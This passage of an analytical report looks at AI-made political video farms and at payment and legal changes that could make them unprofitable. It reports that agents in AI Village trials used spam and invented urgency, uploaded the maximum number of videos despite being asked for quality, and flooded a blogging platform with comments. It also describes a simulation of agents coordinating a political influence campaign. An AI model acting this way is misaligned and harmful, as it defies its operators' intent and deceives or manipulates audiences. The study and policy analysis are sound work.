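Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account of the contest, and AI Digest warns that its summaries may contain mistakes. This one mistakenly says that Opus received 40 orders, that o3 sold nothing and that Gemini never listed a product, all of which conflict with the organiser's results. The agents had misread their order pages, so the summary may repeat their errors. Its claim that the articles exist is probably more reliable than its sales figures.

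It is also unclear whether the articles sold anything. Opus had three times as many orders as Sonnet, but at least some of the buyers were people watching the Village. Sonnet offered T-shirts at $14.99 and made $8.50 profit per order, compared with $5.25 for Opus. The contest is better evidence that an agent will try spam and invented urgency than that these tactics work.

### Agents flood sites without a profit motive too

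Opus produced spam when competing for profit, but agents with other goals behaved in much the same way in newer trials in the Village. This makes it less certain that the competition caused the spam.

On 18 May 2026 the organisers asked a larger group of agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1, to run YouTube channels. They set no contest and did not tell the agents to earn money. They allowed one to ten videos per channel and asked for quality over quantity. According to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), three agents had published ten videos each by the end of the first day, and one sent a message celebrating "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED!"

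The next day, an organiser told them this was the opposite of what she had wanted and limited them to one upload a day. Many of the agents then began reviewing one another's work in detail. GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because it could not properly check the sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had published about forty philosophy videos by the end of the week. A video about attention, with a 40-second exercise for the viewer, got 76 views, which the summary describes as a success.

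The topics it describes are philosophy, web debugging and how AI works, with no party politics. That is mild evidence against the idea that agents free to choose their topics will turn to politics, though these agents had no revenue to gain. They might have chosen differently if they had been paid by the view, as the Kenyan news site's freelance writers did.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports an even more extreme case on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents, where Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. No payment depended on the comments. An agent that can post with almost no effort may keep posting because its goal doesn't specify when to stop, and because raising the number of posts is easier than improving their quality. If so, removing the profit goal wouldn't be enough to prevent the flooding. A limit on uploads worked better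 in the YouTube trial, at least on most of the agents.

Tekofsky writes mainly about agents raising money for charity. In 2025 the Village's agents raised $1,984. In 2026 more capable models worked a similar number of hours and raised $510, even though they made better websites and a promotional video. Tekofsky thinks the main reason is that people were less interested the second time. Viewers also could no longer join the agents' chat, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that an agent's income can depend more on public interest than on the model's ability, which could make Andon's $5,700 hard to repeat.

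### Fifty-five days on YouTube

*I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days* (feralghost, 2026) describes an agent whose operator was unknown and had no existing audience, unlike the organisers of the Village and Andon FM. In late January 2026 the operator put the agent on a rented server and told it to build an audience online. The agent used mostly Claude models, ran every hour to work through a list of tasks, and chose the topics, scripts and pictures for its YouTube videos itself. The operator supplied passwords and did not watch every video before it went up.

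The agent published 104 videos, which drew 8,600 views and four subscribers. The costs were about $115 a month, of which $100 was a flat-rate subscription to Claude. Had the channel qualified for payment, at an RPM of $4 the result would have been:

Revenue = 8,600 × $4 ÷ 1,000 = $34.40

Cost over 55 days = $115 × 55 ÷ 30 = about $211

Each video therefore cost around $2 and needed about 500 views to break even, but the average was 83. Extra videos cost nothing more at a flat rate, so the agent could in theory have broken even by making more of them, but at 83 views each it would have needed nearly 350 a month. The daily uploads were also Shorts, which pay far less. At 50 cents per thousand views, the 8,600 views would have been worth $4.30.

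The agent's first 43 videos combined a synthetic voice with stock footage and got 10 to 20 views each, with no likes or comments. The agent noted the low views in its daily reviews but kept making the same sort of video until the operator added a rule that any problem mentioned in two consecutive reviews became the top priority. It then tried recordings of software in use, animations, and comparisons of named products. A tutorial on building an AI agent got 120 views and a like on its first day.

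Makers of AI video in China drop formats that fail. The agent had the data to do the same, but it needed a person to make it act. It also depended on the operator for access to YouTube. When its permission to use the account lapsed, it could not log in again through a browser, and uploads stopped for five days.

This is one project, and the agent may have helped write the log of its own progress. The log's byline is the name the agent chose for itself, and the agent also writes blog posts. There is no obvious reason to doubt the figures, though, because they are unflattering.

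An agent running any new channel can learn from views but not from income. YouTube shows creators their advertising revenue only once they have some, and a channel with four subscribers is far from qualifying. The agent therefore wouldn't find out which viewers bring in the most revenue unless somebody told it or it looked up published rates. An operator whose channels already earn money could give an agent much better information from the first day.

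An agent with that information might still not choose politics, since other subjects can draw as many views and pay about as well. But popular categories are crowded, and political crises regularly create new subjects that people search for. An agent fast enough to publish within minutes of a headline could be well suited to covering them.

### When the goal is political

In a simulation that the University of Southern California publicised in March 2026, its researchers placed agents running a political influence campaign on an artificial social network among agents playing ordinary users. The campaigning agents amplified one another's posts and settled on the same messages. Telling them which accounts were on their side produced nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy and vote on it.

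The researchers paid no one in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether a profit-seeking agent would take up politics. It is more relevant to what such an agent could do after taking it up. People who run synthetic channels already copy stories between accounts, and a group of agents with a shared income could presumably learn to promote one another's videos in the same way. However, the audience was also simulated, and a platform might detect a group of accounts that always repeat one another.

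Developers have since released stronger models than those in any of these trials. Better models tend to avoid failures like misreading order pages and losing log-ins, so the 55-day log is a poor guide to what an agent could earn now. It is harder to say whether a better model would also be less likely to invent a discount. In the YouTube trial, GPT-5.5 held back work it could not check, while other recent models given the same instructions on the same day quickly reached the upload limit.

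## Which changes to payment or law would weaken the incentive?

A change to payment weakens the incentive to mass-produce political video if it takes much more from content farms than from honest creators. Content farms presumably lose their channels more often than honest creators do, and platforms can use this difference.

### Paying later

Suppose a platform waits three months before paying, and cancels the payment if it removes the channel in the meantime. If *r* is the chance of removal in any month, then:

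Expected share of revenue = (1 − r)³

A content farm with a 20% monthly chance of removal can expect 51% of its revenue. An ordinary channel with a 0.5% chance can expect 98.5%. In the earlier example, 50 videos at $26 each cost $1,300 and the one hit brought in $1,896, for a profit of $596. The hold changes the result as follows:

At $26 a video, with the hold: $1,896 × 0.512 − $1,300 = $329 loss

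At $1 a video, with the hold: $1,896 × 0.512 − $50 = $921 profit

The payment hold makes hired presenters unprofitable, but fully synthetic video still earns a good return. The $1 batch would lose money only if the platform held payments for more than 16 months or removed over 70% of such channels every month.

The calculation assumes that the risk of removal is constant, that all the revenue arrives at once, and that the platform cancels the whole payment. It leaves out the cost of replacing a lost channel. Both removal rates are invented, and 20% looks high. Kapwing's list of large AI slop channels implied a removal rate of about 5.5% a month. At that rate, the operator would keep 84% of the revenue and make a $300 profit at $26 a video. Only four of the 29 accounts that Neylan and colleagues investigated had become inaccessible by April 2026. At 20% a month, about half would disappear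 within three months. A hold therefore does little unless platforms also get better at finding content farms, though it gives them more time to look.

Honest creators would lose more from the wait than from the risk of a mistaken removal. Someone earning $1,000 a month would always be owed $3,000. Borrowing that much at 20% a year would cost $50 a month, or 5% of their income. The platform could pay interest, or exempt the first few hundred dollars each owner earns in a month. It would also need to return cancelled payments to advertisers, since otherwise it would profit from removing channels.

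### Higher thresholds and linked accounts

YouTube's upcoming increase in its watch-hour requirement, from 4,000 to 8,000, works like a fee for opening a channel. If the average view lasts five minutes, the extra 4,000 hours take 48,000 views, which would have earned about $125 at AIR's median rate for news. An honest newcomer gives up that money once, while an operator who opens a hundred replacement channels gives up $12,500.

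Operators may be able to fake part of the audience. In an experiment for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026) bought nearly 100,000 fake comments, likes, shares and views across seven platforms for €252. Four weeks later, 56% of the fake engagement on YouTube was still there. They didn't test whether fake engagement would count towards a payment threshold. X counts only views from Premium subscribers, which should make fakes more expensive.

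Identity checks could stop an operator who has lost one account from earning through another. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), by WHAT TO FIX, a non-profit that studies platform payments, shows that Facebook often let even the same page resume earning. The non-profit examined 290 Facebook pages that a Bosnian fact-checking organisation had checked at least ten times each. Fifty-one had been in a payment scheme. Of the pages that lost payment, 84% got it back, and more than half of the restrictions ended within a month. Some restrictions covered only one payment scheme, so a page could keep earning through another. This weakness is relevant to any operator with several sources of income, though Meta may act differently in other countries.

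Facebook can also delay part of the identity check. An account must supply legal information when it applies, but according to WHAT TO FIX's *What it Means for an Account to be in Meta’s Partner-Publisher List* (2025), it can then earn up to $1,500 over six months before registering a payout account. An operator might test several accounts before Meta learned that they shared a bank account.

WHAT TO FIX wants restrictions to follow the owner across every account, last longer after each offence, and end only after a new application and a human review. Suppose removing one channel stopped payment to all its owner's channels. With ten channels, a 5.5% monthly risk of removal for each, and a three-month hold on payments, the owner would expect to keep 0.945³⁰, or about 18%, of the revenue. The $26 batch would lose $953, and the $1 batch would make only $297. With 22 channels, even the $1 batch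 would lose money.

The calculation assumes that removals are independent. By the same calculation, an honest company with ten channels and a 0.5% risk of removal on each would keep only 86% of its revenue. A human reviewer would need to confirm the first removal before the platform stopped paying for the other nine. Operators could get round the rule by paying other people to register channels, but those people might keep the money.

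### Paying less for some content

A platform could refuse to pay for a whole subject, as X planned to do for American politics when the poster was overseas. An operator with no interest in politics would move to the next most profitable subject. If that earned three-quarters as much, the $1 batch would still make $1,372. Operators would produce less political slop and more slop about something else, which may be acceptable. But honest political reporters would lose all their income from the platform and could not change subjects so easily.

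A ban is also hard to enforce. Meta's rules bar political parties from its payment schemes, but WHAT TO FIX's *How Facebook Monetizes Political Parties* found that Argentine President Javier Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, had been in several since December 2023. Meta took the party's page off its list in October 2025, after the non-profit raised the case with Meta's staff. If Meta missed a governing party, it would probably struggle to classify every post about rent or immigration.

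Platforms could pay by quality without banning any subject. If a platform paid a quarter of the normal rate for low-quality videos, the $26 batch would lose $826 and the $1 batch would make $424. But if the platform measured quality by viewer satisfaction, a false story or an attack on the other side might still score well.

Checking popular videos before paying for them may be more practical. Only one video in the batch of 50 earns anything, so a $20 review would cost about 1% of the $1,896 it earns. It would often be enough to check whether the reported event took place and whether the presenter was using an invented identity, without settling every political argument. If reviews stopped nine payments in ten, a batch of videos made for $1 each would still make a profit of about $140.

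| Change | Result at $26 a video | Result at $1 a video | What an honest creator would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$596 | +$1,846 | 100% |
| Three-month hold, 20% monthly risk | −$329 | +$921 | 98.5% |
| Three-month hold, 5.5% monthly risk | +$300 | +$1,550 | 98.5% |
| The same, with ten linked channels | −$953 | +$297 | 86% for an owner of ten channels |
| No pay for politics | +$122 | +$1,372 | Nothing from political videos |
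| Quarter pay for low quality | −$826 | +$424 | Depends on how well the platform judges quality |
| Reviews stop 90% of payments for hits | −$1,110 | +$140 | Depends on the reviewers' mistakes |

None of these changes alone makes the $1 batch lose money, but with ten linked channels, a hold and reviews combined, it would lose about $15. Smaller reductions in profit could also persuade some operators to stop. If each video took an hour, a profit of $140 would work out to less than $3 an hour.

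### Publishing who gets paid

A public list of paid accounts would help outsiders find and report content farms, though it would not directly reduce an operator's income. Indicator's *How to tell if a social media account is monetized* says it is currently "a bit tricky" for investigators to tell whether a platform is paying an account. DFRLab could have used such a list to check whether YouTube was paying the Ukraine-war channels.

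Meta already publishes something similar. Its *Partner-publisher Lists API* describes lists, meant for advertisers, of accounts that have signed up to earn money. The lists name accounts but not their owners, and show only who is enrolled on a given day. Meta told reporters that being listed does not prove an account has been paid, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly monetized sanctioned content raising EU compliance concerns*. WHAT TO FIX has proposed a permanent archive that would identify both parties to each contract and show whether any money was paid.

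Publishing names would expose some honest people to harassment, especially anonymous critics of governments. A platform could instead publish a code for each owner, with the owner's country and a rough payment range. Researchers would then see that one person was being paid for 13 supposedly independent channels without learning who it was.

### Laws that reach payments

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) imposes the broadest relevant duties. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. They must do this every year, and before launching features that could greatly affect those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response. Neither article names payments to creators as a source of risk, so whether a platform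 must change these payments depends on how regulators read the law.

Victoire Rio (2025), the founder of WHAT TO FIX, argued in *Beyond Content* that European and British law had largely overlooked payment systems. Rio estimated that platforms had shared more than $20 billion with over 6 million accounts in a year. Official attention has since grown. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, noted in its July report on risks that civil society groups were concerned that payment policies might help fund disinformation. But the report is not legal guidance and does not assess whether any platform complied.

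Platforms disclose little about payments in their own risk reports. WHAT TO FIX's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) scored seven of these reports on the subject, from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 for X. The non-profit campaigns for stricter rules and chose the criteria itself. Its *Democracy at Risk* (2026) proposes that regulators read existing law as covering payments. It also calls for reports on how many accounts lose payments and for researchers to have access to payment data.

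Neylan and colleagues argue that YouTube's failure to deal with copied AI videos probably breaches Articles 34 and 35. The European Commission would decide whether it does. No regulator seems to have opened a formal investigation specifically into payments for AI-made political content.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation, and regulators may consider a platform's compliance with it under Article 35. But Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* reports that Meta and Google have withdrawn from key measures to limit what repeat spreaders of misinformation earn, and that X has left the code.

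Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a user's payments because of illegal content or a breach of its rules to give reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. A three-month hold on everyone's payments might not require individual explanations, but cancelling a particular user's payment probably would.

EU sanctions law goes further and can make it a crime to provide money to listed people and organisations. WHAT TO FIX's *Meta Still Allows Accounts Affiliated with EU-Sanctioned FIMI Actors to Access Monetization* (2026) reported that accounts linked to sanctioned pro-Russian figures still appeared to have access to Meta's payment tools. (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.) Meta said it was committed to complying with sanctions. Sanctions law wouldn't stop payments to an ordinary content farm in Sri Lanka or the Netherlands,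 because its owner is not under sanctions.

China has the most direct rule. In a 2023 notice, its internet regulator told platforms to require three months without violations before an account can start earning. When a platform bans an account from posting, it must also suspend payment for two or three times as long as the ban. It must refuse payment to anyone who uses several accounts together to exploit news events for malicious marketing. This last requirement comes close to describing the networks on YouTube, but the Chinese state also decides which political posts count as violations.

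### Laws that reach only labels or removal

The EU's AI Act sets labelling rules but doesn't require platforms to withhold money from unlabelled videos. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for companies that provide or use AI systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to adapt, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video had taken effect. Hidden marks could help platforms find AI content for their own payment rules.

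Labelling rules also took effect in China in September 2025, in South Korea in January 2026 and in India in February 2026. Like YouTube's own labels, these rules would do little about hired presenters.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but an invented story about Labour usually isn't illegal. The offence of foreign interference requires a link to a foreign power, so someone abroad who only wants advertising money would not normally commit it.

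The United States has no federal law that requires platforms to stop paying for false political content. Meta's rule against paying for false posts is also much weaker there now, because the user-written notes that replaced fact-checking carry no penalties.

A stricter federal law would have trouble surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *Simon & Schuster* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that put criminals' income from describing their crimes into escrow, where victims could claim it. The court held that a financial burden imposed because of what someone says is presumptively unconstitutional. A law that held back payments only for political videos would face the same objection. A law that delayed all payments, or required every paid channel owner to prove their identity, would have a better chance of being upheld. The First Amendment does not stop YouTube from adopting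 any of these rules itself.

### What advertisers can do

An advertiser can refuse to appear beside political videos, or demand a refund after finding that its money went to a content farm. If departing advertisers reduced RPM by 30%, the profit on the $26 batch would fall from $596 to about $27, while the $1 batch would still make $1,277. Blocking all political content would also take money from real news organisations. Science Feedback found that platforms gave advertisers inadequate tools for avoiding unreliable content, so even a careful company may have to either fund some of it or avoid political content altogether.

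American law gives each company wide freedom to decide where to advertise. Agreements between companies are riskier, because competition law can treat a joint refusal to do business as an illegal boycott. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers over an alleged boycott. Within days, before any court had ruled on the claim, the cost of the lawsuit led the federation to close the programme through which its members had developed common standards for harmful content.

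In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. A client can still give its own instructions about where its ads run. Advertisers probably face less legal risk if each acts separately and objects to fake identities or copied scripts rather than to a political view.

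### Objections to restricting payment

Losing payment can silence someone even if their videos stay online. Civil society groups worry that creators who depend on this income avoid certain subjects or words, according to the European Board for Digital Services. Lawfare reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" and that the Commission rejects the charge. The digital-rights group EFF has warned that the Digital Services Act could lead platforms to remove too much speech.

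These objections are strongest against topic bans and penalties for falsehood, which require someone to judge what a person said. A hold on every account or a limit on linked accounts doesn't depend on the message. Platforms would still make mistakes, so creators need reasons for decisions, a prompt appeal and compensation when the platform was wrong. Rio argues that platforms should share more revenue with creators overall, so money taken from content farms could go to honest channels.

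Reviewers who check whether videos are true will have trouble with satire. The AI Act makes allowances for artistic, satirical and fictional works, according to *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026). A payment rule could do the same for obvious jokes, such as the Lego videos about Trump. But an operator could add the word "parody" to the description of an invented news report, so the exemption should depend on whether an ordinary viewer would recognise the joke.

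Reviewers may also judge one party more harshly than another. One way to test this is to give them two versions of the same script, one attacking Donald Trump and the other Gavin Newsom, and compare their decisions. This would be a better test than publishing the number of penalties on each side, which could differ because one side has more content farms. It would reveal bias in individual judgements, but not in the choice of which channels to examine.

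Restrictions could hurt people in poorer countries most, because the same payment is worth more there and fewer alternatives may be available. A ban based on the owner's country would exclude honest creators along with people like the woman in West Java who posted about Australian politics. Rules that apply equally in every country are fairer, but a three-month wait is still harder on someone with no savings. Exempting a small monthly amount would help, but the limit would need to apply per owner, because someone with a hundred channels could otherwise claim the exemption a hundred times.
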